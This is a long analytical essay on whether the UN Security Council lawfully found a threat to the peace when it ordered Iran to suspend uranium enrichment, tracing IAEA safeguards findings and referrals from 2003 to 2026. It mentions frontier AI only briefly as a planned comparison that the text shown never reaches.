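# Security Council threat determinations based on lost confidence: the Iran enrichment suspension and the case of frontier AI

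## The Council's powers and the Iran dispute before 2006

On 31 July 2006 the United Nations Security Council ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, which makes fuel for nuclear reactors and can also make the core of a nuclear weapon. Resolution 1696 passed by 14 votes to 1, with Qatar against. The order also covered reprocessing, which chemically separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, and research and development. Iran had one month to comply or face possible economic and diplomatic sanctions. According to the United Nations' *Summary of UN Security Council 5500th Meeting* (2006), the Council was concerned that after more than three years the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check civilian nuclear programmes, still could not give assurances about undeclared nuclear material and activities in Iran.

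The order was unusual. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids Iran to acquire nuclear weapons, but Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Nobody had proved that Iran was building a weapon, and the resolution did not explicitly state that Iran threatened the peace. In the chamber, the American representative called the pursuit of nuclear weapons a direct threat to international peace and security. Iran's representative replied that a peaceful programme posed no such threat, and the Council acted without settling which of them was right.

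If the order rested on a finding of threat at all, the Council made a preventive finding, before any harm had occurred or anyone had proved hostile intent. Whether the Council could use the same method to halt work on frontier AI depends first on what the Charter allows and on what the inspectors in Iran did and did not know. Frontier AI here means the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the work of training them.

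### Recommendations and orders

The Council's powers come from the United Nations Charter of 1945. Under Article 24, the member states give the Council "primary responsibility" for international peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. Under Article 25, they agree to "accept and carry out" its decisions, so a decision binds even states that voted against it or had no vote. In *UN Resolution 1696 Moots Iranian Legal Claims*, Reed (2006) also cited Article 103, under which Charter obligations prevail over those in any other treaty, and concluded that the resolution's order to suspend enrichment overrode whatever right Iran had under the NPT.

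However, much of what the Council adopts is advice. Chapter VI of the Charter (Articles 33 to 38) deals with disputes whose continuance is "likely to endanger" peace and security. The parties must first try negotiation, mediation, arbitration or some other peaceful means. Any member state may bring the dispute to the Council, which may investigate it and recommend a procedure or terms of settlement. A state that rejects a recommendation may face political consequences, but it ordinarily does not violate a Charter duty.

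Chapter VII is where the Council can give orders, and its articles run in a rough sequence:

1. Under Article 39 the Council determines whether something threatens the peace, or whether a state has already breached it or committed aggression. A finding that there is a threat is called a threat determination, and it opens the powers that follow.
2. Under Article 40 the Council may call on the parties to comply with provisional measures, interim steps that keep a situation from getting worse. These are "without prejudice" to anyone's rights or claims, but the Council must take account of a failure to comply.
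3. Under Article 41 it may decide on measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations.
4. Under Article 42, if it considers those measures inadequate, it may use armed force.

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace or set a standard of proof for finding one. Its text distinguishes only between a dispute "likely to endanger" peace, which belongs to Chapter VI, and an existing threat, which belongs to Chapter VII. Since a threat is itself a claim about what may happen, the difference is a matter of degree, and the Council decides where the line falls. Its decision matters when the concern is an industrial plant inside one country's borders, because Article 2(7) keeps the UN out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state but exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

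Article 27 of the UN Charter requires nine of the Council's fifteen votes for any substantive decision, including the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Any of the five can therefore veto a text by voting against it. An abstention is not a veto, as *Raising the stakes* (Persbo, 2005) pointed out when Russian and Chinese support for action on Iran looked doubtful. A party to a dispute must abstain from Chapter VI decisions but not from Chapter VII decisions, so a permanent member can veto coercive measures against itself.

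Al-Jbori (2026), in *Is there a credibility gap at the heart of the UN Charter?*, argues that Article 39 works less as a legal standard than as a voting outcome. Much of this is persuasive, but the Iran case shows that evidence and time also had some influence. In September 2005, as Langenbach of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies recounted, Russia and China argued that the IAEA could resolve the matter itself, and the case stayed with the agency in Vienna. Ten months later, both voted for the Security Council's order that Iran suspend enrichment.

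### What enrichment is, and what inspectors can see

Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238. About one atom in 140 is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Enrichment raises that share. A conversion plant first turns milled ore (yellowcake) into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when warmed. Centrifuges then spin the gas at very high speed to separate the slightly lighter molecules from the heavier ones. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators link many in cascades. The same kind of centrifuge can produce low-enriched uranium for power reactors and highly enriched uranium for weapons (Congressional Research Service, *Iran's Nuclear Program*, 2025).

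Making reactor fuel involves most of the enrichment needed to make weapons-grade uranium. In natural uranium, about one atom in 140 is uranium-235. Reactor fuel contains up to about 5%, or one atom in 20, so a plant making it has removed about 120 of the 139 other atoms that accompanied each atom of uranium-235. Weapons-grade uranium, at around 90%, requires removing most of the remaining 19. The plant's operators could do this by rearranging the cascades or feeding the product back through them. At Natanz, in central Iran, the government was building a pilot plant for some 1,000 centrifuges and a commercial plant for more than 50,000. It declared that neither would enrich uranium above 5%.

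Safeguards are how the IAEA checks such a declaration. The NPT obliges every party without nuclear weapons to accept them, and Iran concluded its safeguards agreement in 1974. The state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements and samples, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. These methods are a sound way to detect whether declared material has gone missing, but they are much weaker at finding an undeclared plant, because uranium that was never recorded causes no discrepancy in the records. The Congressional Research Service notes that, in practice, this kind of agreement gives inspectors access only to what the government has declared.

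An Additional Protocol is an optional supplementary agreement that lets inspectors demand more information and access to more places. Iran signed one in December 2003 and applied it for about two years without ratifying it. Even then, the inspectors' mandate was tied to nuclear material. In November 2004 the IAEA acknowledged in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) that it had limited legal authority to investigate possible weapons work without some link to such material.

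One example was Lavisan-Shian, a site in Tehran that had housed a physics research centre advising the Ministry of Defence. Iran had since razed the buildings, which it said was because of a property dispute between the ministry and the city. Inspectors took soil and vegetation samples in June 2004 and found no nuclear material. But they warned that the razing would have made any such material very hard to detect, and that with the buildings gone they could not verify what had happened there.

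### From the 2002 disclosures to the 2006 order

The public dispute began in August 2002, when an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran had built nuclear facilities without telling the IAEA. Some of its information proved accurate. Inspectors visited the sites in February 2003, and Iran acknowledged the two plants at Natanz but denied having tested centrifuges with nuclear material anywhere. Samples from a Tehran workshop, the Kalaye Electric Company, then showed particles of enriched uranium that matched nothing in Iran's declared inventory. In October 2003 Iran admitted to testing centrifuges there in 1999 and 2002 with 1.9 kg of imported uranium hexafluoride, as part of a programme that turned out to be 18 years old. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) records that Iranian officials had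 earlier blamed the missing gas on leaking valves.

That same October, Iran reached an understanding with France, Germany and the United Kingdom that it would voluntarily suspend enrichment and cooperate fully. The IAEA's Board of Governors, the 35 states that direct the agency's work, held off on reporting the case to the Security Council. The suspension took effect on 10 November 2003, but a dispute soon arose over what it covered. In May 2004 Iran maintained that it had never promised to stop producing uranium hexafluoride, the feed for the centrifuges. In June it announced that it would resume making and assembling centrifuges, and by October workers at Natanz had assembled 135 new rotors.

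The Paris Agreement of November 2004, again with the three European governments, was more exact. It covered the manufacture, import, assembly and testing of centrifuges, as well as all uranium conversion. Within days Iran asked to keep up to 20 sets of centrifuge components for research. The 2006 order explicitly included research and development, so it allowed no such exemption.

The talks failed over what should follow the suspension. The Europeans would accept only a permanent end to enrichment as an "objective guarantee" of peaceful purpose, and Iran had ruled that out from the start. Persbo blamed both sides for negotiating from fixed preconditions. On 1 August 2005 Iran gave notice that it would resume uranium conversion at its Esfahan plant, and a week later it began feeding in ore concentrate.

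Iran broke no binding rule in doing so. The IAEA Board's own resolution of 11 August 2005 described the suspension as a "voluntary, non-legally binding confidence-building measure". Reed, who had no sympathy for Iran's position, conceded that neither the NPT nor the IAEA's statute lets the agency require a state to stop fuel-cycle work. Only the Security Council could order a halt. The Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement in September 2005. It reported the case to the Council in February 2006, after Iran had announced that it would resume centrifuge research, and the Council ordered a halt that July.

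### Breach, diversion, intent and confidence

Arguments about Iran tend to slide between four different claims, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the next.

There was no serious dispute that Iran had broken its duty to tell the IAEA about the material, facilities and designs covered by its safeguards agreement. The agency's November 2004 list of breaches included a 1991 import of natural uranium, centrifuge tests, two laser enrichment plants and the separation of a small amount of plutonium. Most of the quantities were small, and the material would have needed further processing before it could be used in a weapon, but the activities belonged to the most sensitive stages of the fuel cycle. Persbo observed that Iran had breached Article III of the NPT, which requires safeguards, but that the evidence had not shown a breach of Article II, which bans the weapons themselves.

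Diversion means moving nuclear material out of peaceful use and into weapons. In November 2004 the IAEA reported that it had accounted for all of Iran's declared material and that none of it had gone to prohibited activities. This finding favoured Iran, but it covered only declared material. In the same paragraph, the agency stated that it could not yet conclude that Iran had no undeclared material or activities.

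Intent to build a weapon is harder to establish than quantities of uranium, because inspectors have to infer it. In November 2003 the IAEA reported "no evidence" that the undeclared material and activities were related to a weapons programme, but added that, given Iran's record of concealment, it would need time before it could call the programme exclusively peaceful. The individual findings were mixed. Between 1989 and 1993 Iranian scientists had irradiated bismuth, which yields polonium-210, a substance used in nuclear batteries, such as those for space probes, and in the triggers of some bomb designs. Iran said it had wanted the polonium for batteries. The IAEA had no concrete evidence against this but was somewhat unsure that it was plausible, because polonium-210 loses half its radioactivity in 138 days and a source that short-lived has very few applications. On the other hand, the highly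 enriched particles, which had looked like the most damaging find, seemed on balance to have arrived on second-hand imported parts, as Iran had claimed.

Persbo also inferred from the scale of Iran's fuel cycle that it was too small for electricity but well suited to weapons. The Esfahan plant could produce 200 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride a year, while the power stations that Iran planned would need about 1,800, although Iran might have meant to expand the fuel cycle. A government can intend to build weapons without breaking the rules. It could declare every centrifuge, comply for years and then leave the treaty with the plant intact, which worried several observers at the time.

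A claim of lost confidence concerns what other states can know and how far they can rely on Iran's word. ElBaradei (2004) said in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*, "A confidence deficit has been created, and confidence needs to be restored." An unfinished inquiry does not create such a deficit by itself. The IAEA's safeguards statement for 2004 listed 37 states for which it was still evaluating whether undeclared material or activities existed, and nobody proposed to take all of them to the Security Council. Iran differed because it had a history of concealment, which gave inspectors a reason to discount its later statements even where those were true.

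Correcting the breaches did not restore confidence in Iran. By November 2004 Iran had filed the missing reports and presented its declared material for inspection, and the IAEA recorded good progress. The agency then asked for more than the law required, including interviews with individuals and visits to military workshops. Iran's representatives called the process politicised, and Persbo acknowledged that the agency might be holding Iran to a stricter standard than comparable states. The argument for a stricter standard is that a state that hid a programme for 18 years should not get the same benefit of the doubt as one that hid nothing. But no treaty set out how much extra openness Iran owed.

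## How unresolved safeguards questions reached the Council

The IAEA could not order Iran to stop enriching uranium, but it could take the case to the Security Council, which had that power. The IAEA's founding treaty, its 1956 Statute, contains two duties to report to the Council, and the Board of Governors relied on both.

Under Article XII.C, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board then calls on the state to remedy at once any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and it "shall report the non-compliance" to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state does not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off the agency's assistance, and the agency may suspend the state's membership rights.

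Under Article III.B.4, the agency must notify the Council if its work gives rise to "questions that are within the competence of the Security Council". An unresolved question is enough, provided it bears on international peace and security. Unlike Article XII.C, Article III.B.4 does not require the Board to establish that a state broke its agreement.

Both articles use the word "shall", but neither sets a deadline. The Board decides such matters by a simple majority of the members present and voting, and no member has a veto. The other Board members could therefore outvote Russia and China, although either country could veto an order in the Security Council.

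### The resolution of September 2005

The IAEA Board made both findings in a single resolution, GOV/2005/77, on 24 September 2005 (IAEA, 2005). Twenty-two members voted for it and Venezuela voted against. Twelve abstained, including Russia, China, Brazil and South Africa (IAEA, *Board of Governors Vote Tally*, 2005).

In paragraph 1 the Board found that Iran's "many failures and breaches" of its safeguards agreement constituted non-compliance under Article XII.C. As evidence it cited the Director General's report of November 2003, so it had known the facts for almost two years. That report was written 21 months before Iran restarted its conversion plant. The Board raised Iran's refusal to suspend enrichment-related work and to ratify the Additional Protocol separately, in the preamble and among its requests. The text therefore does not support the account by Security Council Report (2006),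 an organisation that follows the Council's work, which described the failures as essentially that refusal. The difference matters because the suspension was voluntary, so ending it could not have breached the safeguards agreement.

In paragraph 2, the Board found that questions within the Council's competence had arisen from Iran's history of concealment, the nature of its activities, the issues that had come to light during inspections since September 2002, and "the resulting absence of confidence" that its programme was exclusively peaceful.

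The word "resulting" presents the absence of confidence as a conclusion, and the preamble supplies most of the reasoning:

- Iran had pursued a policy of concealment until October 2003, and the Board was "uncertain of Iran's motives". This gave it a reason not to take Iran's later statements on trust.
- The gaps in the agency's knowledge concerned "proliferation sensitive" work. A wrong guess about enrichment or plutonium separation could be very costly.
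- After two and a half years of intensive inspections, the agency still could not clarify some important issues or conclude that Iran had no undeclared material. The doubt was therefore about the present as well as the past.

The Iran case depended on a combination of enrichment technology, a record of concealment and an unfinished IAEA evaluation. Japan and Brazil also enrich uranium, but they do so openly and under safeguards. Many states had unfinished evaluations in 2005 without a record of hiding centrifuges. If Iran had concealed something of no use in a weapon, the IAEA could probably have dealt with it alone.

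The Board also recorded points in Iran's favour, including its right to peaceful nuclear energy and its "good progress" in correcting the breaches. But this progress could not resolve the questions in paragraph 2, because Iran might still have had something else to declare.

That day the Board postponed its report to the Security Council, leaving the "timing and content" to be decided later (paragraph 3). In paragraph 4 it urged Iran to restore the suspension, ratify the Additional Protocol and reconsider a planned heavy-water reactor, a type well suited to making plutonium. It also backed the agency's requests for access beyond Iran's formal obligations. The Board extended the delay in November. The US government's *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006) explained the delay as another chance for Iran to choose diplomacy.

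### The referral of February 2006

Iran broke the agency's seals on its centrifuge equipment on 10 and 11 January 2006, with inspectors present. The Board met in special session and on 4 February adopted GOV/2006/14, by 27 votes to 3 according to RFE/RL's *IAEA Final Resolution*. The Board asked Director General ElBaradei to tell the Council which steps the Board required of Iran, and to send the Council all the agency's reports and resolutions on the case. He did so the same day.

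In September the Board had asked Iran to suspend "all enrichment-related activity" and reprocessing. In February the IAEA (2006) Board expanded the demand to include research and development and specified that the agency must verify the suspension. The Council's order in July had the same scope. The Board had no power to impose the steps described as "required", but this no longer mattered once the Council took them up.

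The referral also led to inspectors losing access. The Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) had warned in September that Iran would end its voluntary concessions if the Board insisted on its resolution. On 6 February 2006 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and asked the agency to remove any seals and cameras that went beyond normal safeguards. Five days later it fed uranium gas into a single centrifuge at Natanz, and on 15 February into a cascade of ten. The IAEA reported that inspectors could no longer effectively monitor Iran's centrifuge research outside the Natanz pilot plant.

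### What inspectors still did not know

ElBaradei's report of 27 February 2006 set out the outstanding questions that the Council would consider. Much of the report concerned purchases that Iran had made a decade or two earlier from a clandestine supply network. Purchase records could help inspectors narrow down what Iran might be hiding. If they could account for every centrifuge part that had arrived, they would know that none were left for a secret plant.

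Iran had obtained two centrifuge designs, the P-1 and the more advanced P-2. For the P-1, it showed inspectors a handwritten page recording a 1987 offer of a sample centrifuge, drawings for a complete plant and materials for 2,000 machines. Iran said it had accepted only part of the offer and had no other record of it. It also had no paperwork for the meetings that led to its purchase of 500 sets of P-1 components in the mid-1990s, and its account of the events before that purchase differed from those of key members of the network. Delivery documents tended to confirm that Iran had bought some other equipment directly from other suppliers. ElBaradei reported some progress on the chronology but could not verify that Iran's account was correct and complete.

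Iran's account of its P-2 centrifuge work was harder to verify. Iran said it had received only drawings in the mid-1990s and had done nothing with them until 2002, when a contractor began work on a modified version. The agency had information that P-2 components might have arrived during those years, which Iran denied. Inspectors also asked about a mid-2003 inquiry for 900 magnets suited to the design. Iran replied that it had never ordered or received them. ElBaradei had no documents to confirm or refute the seven-year gap in P-2 work.

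The contamination question was whether enriched uranium particles found in Iran had come from abroad or from undeclared enrichment inside the country. In December 2005 inspectors sampled a centrifuge that another state had received from the network that supplied Iran. The results strengthened Iran's claim that most of the highly enriched particles had arrived on imported parts. ElBaradei could not yet account for the other highly enriched particles or for the low-enriched ones.

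The most troubling paper was a 15-page document on turning uranium hexafluoride into metal and casting it into hemispheres, a shape used in nuclear weapons. It gave no dimensions for the components. Iran said the network had supplied the document without being asked. Iran let inspectors read and seal it but refused to give them a copy. ElBaradei found no sign that anyone had used the document, and Iran's experiments with uranium metal did not appear to have followed its procedures. He could not establish when or why Iran had acquired it and called its presence in Iran "a matter of concern".

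Iran's plutonium experiments were small, but the measurements did not match its account of them. Plutonium-240 builds up as uranium stays in a reactor, so its share of a sample helps show how the plutonium was made. Eight plutonium-coated discs contained significantly less plutonium-240 than the solution Iran said the plutonium had come from. Tests on stored uranium targets also indicated that they had spent longer in the reactor than Iran's figures implied. ElBaradei could establish that the figures were inconsistent but not yet why. The agency was still assessing some clarifications Iran had sent on 15 February.

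Other questions concerned the military. Inspectors had asked since 2004 about equipment bought through the physics centre at Lavisan-Shian, and on 26 February the centre's former head told them the equipment had been for a university. Intelligence passed to the agency described a "Green Salt Project", which linked uranium conversion with tests of high explosives and the design of a missile warhead's re-entry vehicle. Iran called the documents fabrications, and the agency had not determined whether they were genuine. At the military site of Parchin, inspectors saw nothing unusual in the buildings they visited and found no nuclear material in their samples.

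ElBaradei's overall conclusion had not changed since November 2004. He reported no sign of diversion but could not give assurance that Iran had no undeclared material or activities. Much of the difficulty came from missing records. Inspectors could not tell whether Iran was withholding them or they had never existed, although the investigation of the supply network suggested that Iran should have had more. If Iran had kept no minutes of its secret purchases, it could not have answered some of the agency's requests even if it wanted to. A demand for a complete history needs a way to handle cases where the records never existed.

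On 29 March, in a meeting that lasted five minutes (United Nations, 2006), the Council responded with a presidential statement, a text that all members agree to and the President reads out. The Council expressed "serious concern" about the outstanding issues, called on Iran to take the steps the Board had listed, and asked ElBaradei to report back within 30 days. The statement did not find a threat to the peace or bind Iran, which made it acceptable to Russia. Russia described it as the Council's common view that Iran should cooperate fully with the agency (Iran Watch, *Press Release Regarding U.N. Security Council Presidential Statement on Iranian Nuclear Program*, 2006). Iran kept enriching, and in July the Council ordered it to suspend enrichment.

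### Whether the Board exceeded its mandate

Iran has argued since 2005 that the Board had no right to send its case to the Council without proof of diversion. The foreign ministry called the September finding "purely political" and pointed out that the Director General had reported no diversion. Two decades later, Iran's ambassador to the agency, Najafi (2026), argued in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that Article XII.C requires credible and verifiable evidence of a safeguards breach, and that the agency had never reported the diversion of "even one gram".

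The Board needs evidence of a breach, as Najafi says, but diversion is only one kind of breach. Under Article XII.C, inspectors check the state's nuclear accounts and its compliance with its undertaking not to use material for military purposes and with "all other conditions" in its agreement. A state that secretly imports uranium and tests centrifuges with it has broken its reporting obligations, whatever it meant to do with the material. By late 2003, Iran had admitted enough breaches of this kind to support paragraph 1 of the Board's resolution. Article III.B.4 requires even less, since it refers only to "questions".

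A more technical objection concerns the wording of Article XII.C, which refers to "recipient" states and "projects" because much of the Statute deals with nuclear assistance supplied through the agency. Iran's centrifuges had not come from the agency. However, the opening of Article XII extends its coverage to other arrangements in which the parties ask the agency to apply safeguards. Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement also provides for reports under Article XII.C when the agency cannot verify that no diversion has taken place. The Board did not cite Article 19 in September 2005, but it did in 2025.

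Iran could also say that it had corrected most of the breaches before the Board ruled on them, but under the Statute, the duty to report a breach does not depend on whether it has been corrected. That duty comes earlier in the article than penalties such as the loss of assistance, which are available only if a state fails to correct a breach.

Iran had a better case against the Board's demands than against its report to the Council. The Board could only urge Iran to suspend enrichment, which was lawful, and to ratify the Additional Protocol, which was optional. Neither step would remedy a failure to declare uranium. The Board was entitled to tell the Council that it lacked confidence, but it could not by itself legally require Iran to restore that confidence. Article XVII of the IAEA Statute sends unsettled disputes about the Statute to the International Court of Justice, but neither side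 took this one there.

### The finding of June 2025 and the referral of 2026

The Board closed its file on Iran's past nuclear work in December 2015, after Iran and six powers agreed a nuclear deal. A new inquiry began after inspectors found uranium particles at sites Iran had never declared. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, as MyJoyOnline reported. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against.

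The IAEA resolution *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) rests on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. The agency had concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad were part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. It could not tell whether Iran had used up the material from these sites, mixed it with declared stocks or kept it outside safeguards. Some of these questions were old. Iran had razed Lavisan-Shian before inspectors took samples there in 2004, and the agency still could not account for some of the uranium from the metal experiments of 1995 to 2000.

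The Board followed the method of 2005 but tightened the wording. It again made findings under both articles of the Statute, and added a finding under Article 19 that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. Instead of an "absence of confidence", the phrase used in 2005, the Board cited the Director General's inability to give assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful. Outsiders can more easily check whether the Director General has given an assurance than whether 35 governments feel confident. The Board then deferred its report to the Council, in almost the same words as in 2005.

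Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attack. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in late June under a law passed by its parliament. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged facilities, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but Iran refused them access to the bombed ones. The agency lost track of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, had warned that this stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but said this did not mean Iran had one. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

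The Board made its finding on 12 June 2025, according to The Express Tribune (2026), and the resolutions confirm that date. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) instead dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal of access after the strikes. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), which the Board adopted on 10 June 2026 by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, only "recalls" the earlier finding. It also expresses regret that Iran had not remedied its non-compliance over the past year, and it cites the denial of access as part of that complaint, which may explain the discrepancy.

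The Board found Iran in non-compliance before the bombing began, over uranium traces that Iran had failed to explain for years. Iran therefore cannot say that the bombing caused the whole problem. It could have said so if the Board had first found non-compliance in 2026, over access to bombed sites.

On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. China, Russia and Niger voted against. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the sponsors, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, presented the report as a legal duty. They said the Board had repeatedly delayed its mandatory report for more than a year to give Iran time to change course, and that Iran had allowed no inspections in the latest reporting period. The Statute does require a report, but it sets no date, so the decision to report in September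 was still a political choice.

Najafi answered that safe access to the damaged sites was "materially impossible", and that the agency had itself withdrawn its inspectors because of the danger. He cited the treaty-law rules on impossibility of performance and fundamental change of circumstances, and insisted that Iran had not suspended its obligations but was unable to perform them. This is a strong argument about inspections of bombed plants during a war, but a less convincing one about the rest of what Iran withheld. Iran's parliament had passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and in September President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which suggests that Iran was also using access as leverage. The Board had also asked for a written account of Iran's nuclear stocks, which Iran could have provided without letting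 anyone into a damaged building, although such a list could help anyone planning another strike.

### What the Council has done since

Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicising a technical matter. According to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026), Russia also argued in the Council that resolution 2231, which had endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, expired on 18 October 2025, and that the Council's consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue ended then. Western governments hold that they had already restored the earlier sanctions through the deal's snapback procedure. Either way, the Board's duty to report non-compliance comes from the IAEA Statute, not resolution 2231.

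Russia and China could use their vetoes whether or not they won the legal argument. On 17 September, eight days after the referral, they blocked a US draft that would have extended a panel of experts on the Iran sanctions for another year. Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) gives the vote as 11 to 2, with Somalia and Pakistan abstaining. The panel had existed only on paper because the Council had never approved its members.

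The Council met on 27 October to discuss the referral. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that Grossi asked Iran for immediate access. Russia disputed the legality of the meeting. The members heard another briefing on 7 December and debated the Secretary-General's latest report, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Three months after the referral, the Council had issued no new order to Iran.

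In 2006, when Iran was still testing centrifuges in its pilot plant, the Security Council took less than six months to go from referral to a binding order. By 2026, Iran's unverified stock of enriched uranium was far more dangerous, but the permanent members no longer agreed on what to do about it, and one of the states asking the Council to act was at war with Iran.

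## Whether the Council found a threat to the peace

By July 2006 the Council had the IAEA's reports, the Board's finding of non-compliance and Iran's refusal to stop enriching. On the usual reading of the Charter, it also had to determine under Article 39 that a threat to the peace existed before it could order a halt. The IAEA had no power to make that determination for it. The Council never wrote one into resolution 1696 or the four sanctions resolutions that followed, and lawyers disagree about whether it made one anyway.

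The old texts matter again because Western governments hold that snapback restored them in 2025. In March 2026 the United States, as Council president, tried to present a report on behalf of the old sanctions committee. China and Russia objected that the committee no longer existed, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

### The wording of the five resolutions

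The most important sentence in resolution 1696 comes near the end of the preamble, where the Council expressed concern about the "proliferation risks" of Iran's nuclear work, recalled its primary responsibility for peace and security, and was "determined to prevent an aggravation of the situation". It then declared that it was acting under Article 40. The drafters took the phrase about primary responsibility from Article 24 and the one about aggravation from the opening of Article 40, but they took nothing from Article 39. Spies and Burroughs (2006), of the Lawyers' Committee on Nuclear Policy, pointed out on the day of the vote that the word "threat" does not appear in the resolution.

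"Proliferation" means the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Council had affirmed in resolution 1540 (2004) that this is a threat to international peace and security. Together, the two texts amount to a finding that Iran's programme risked producing a threat. The legal argument is largely about whether finding such a risk counts as finding a threat to the peace.

The Council kept the phrase "proliferation risks" through four rounds of sanctions:

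| Resolution | Date | For, against, abstaining | Article cited | Concern stated alongside the proliferation risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1696 | 31 July 2006 | 14, 1, 0 | 40 | An aggravation of the situation |
| 1737 | 23 December 2006 | 15, 0, 0 | 41 | Iran's failure to meet the IAEA Board's requirements and obey resolution 1696 |
| 1747 | 24 March 2007 | 15, 0, 0 | 41 | The same failure, now including resolution 1737 |
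| 1803 | 3 March 2008 | 14, 0, 1 | 41 | The same failure, now including resolution 1747 |
| 1929 | 9 June 2010 | 12, 2, 1 | 41 | None in the same sentence |

From December 2006 the Council could cite Iran's disobedience as well as its centrifuges. The United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006) described the first sanctions as a way to give effect to the July demand, which Iran had not met. Disobedience was easier to prove than danger, since inspectors could see the centrifuges turning. But disobedience could not make the July order valid. If the Council had no power to order the suspension, Iran did nothing unlawful by ignoring it.

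The Council had a standard phrase available for finding a threat to the peace. In 2011, before authorising force in Libya, it wrote that it was "determining" that the situation there continued to constitute a threat to international peace and security.

### The case for an implied finding

Reed had no doubt that the Council had determined that there was a threat to the peace. Article 39 makes the Council responsible for deciding whether a threat exists, and in Reed's view the Council did so by adopting resolution 1696.

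The structure of the Charter supports this. The heading of Chapter VII names only threats to the peace, breaches of the peace and acts of aggression. No one on the Council accused Iran of either of the last two, so the Council must have had a threat in mind when it used Chapter VII. Article 40 allows provisional measures "before" the recommendations and measures provided for in Article 39. The more natural reading is that provisional measures come after the finding that sanctions or force would require, but before the sanctions or force themselves, though the wording can also be read as letting the Council skip the finding. Tyler Cullis wrote in the discussion below Butt's law blog post, *Reforming UN Security Council Nuclear Sanctions Practice*, that most scholars who had addressed the point thought Article 40 required the same finding as the articles after it.

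The United Kingdom had used the argument before. In 1998 the Council imposed an arms embargo over Kosovo in resolution 1160, also without an express determination. The British delegate said that by acting under Chapter VII the Council showed that it considered the situation a threat.

In July 2006, six days before the vote, the American ambassador, John Bolton, told reporters that a resolution did not need an "abbra cadabra" to be binding, and that the Council could show its intention in a variety of ways. Whether the Council meant to bind states is a separate question from whether it found a threat to the peace, because a clear order can still lack a proper basis.

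Some critics of the resolution accepted that it bound Iran. In *The Security Council on Iran*, Joyner thought Western policy premature because nobody had produced evidence of a continuing breach. He still concluded that Iran now had a legal duty under Articles 25 and 103 of the Charter to suspend enrichment, and he did not ask whether the Council had first found a threat.

An implied finding means that Article 39 constrains the Council very little. If citing Chapter VII proves that the Council found a threat, every resolution that cites the chapter automatically meets the requirement to find one. A reader also cannot tell which facts the finding rests on, so the target state does not know what it would have to disprove.

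### The case that the Council made no finding

In *Let's Get Into the Legalities*, a doctoral thesis on the Iran case, Coffey (2016) argued that the Council never determined that a threat to the peace existed, and that its order to suspend enrichment therefore had no legal basis. Much of the argument relies on the wording of Article 39, under which the Council shall "determine the existence" of a threat.

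"Existence", on this view, means that the threat must be real and present. Coffey drew on the international lawyer Alexander Orakhelashvili, who holds that a threat must be objectively ascertainable from factors such as its scale and gravity, and on James Fry, who concludes that Chapter VII does not allow preventive action. The word "risks" instead fits the language of Chapter VI, which covers disputes merely "likely to endanger" peace. Orakhelashvili wrote that the Council's rhetoric on Iran came very close to Article 39 without reaching it, and inferred that the Council knew it had no valid case for using the article. Orakhelashvili also supervised Coffey's thesis, so their opinions should not be counted as wholly independent.

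The argument from "existence" proves less than it seems to, because the word requires a threat to be real in the present but does not settle how near the harm has to be. If a state were openly building a bomb that it could not finish before 2015, the threat would already exist even though the harm would come years later.

Coffey argues that "determine" means to establish something by research, as it does in Article 34, which lets the Council investigate a dispute. The Council relied on the IAEA and sent no mission of its own. This argument is the weakest part of Coffey's case, because under Article 34 the Council "may" investigate but doesn't have to, and by July 2006 the IAEA had been investigating for more than three years. A second team of inspectors would have found the same records missing.

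The wording is harder to explain away, because the Council had a familiar formula for finding a threat and plainly chose to leave it out five times in four years. As a fallback, Coffey at one point describes the Council as "tacitly asserting" a threat and objects that the threat was not genuine. Coffey thereby concedes that a finding can be implied, and the dispute becomes a factual one.

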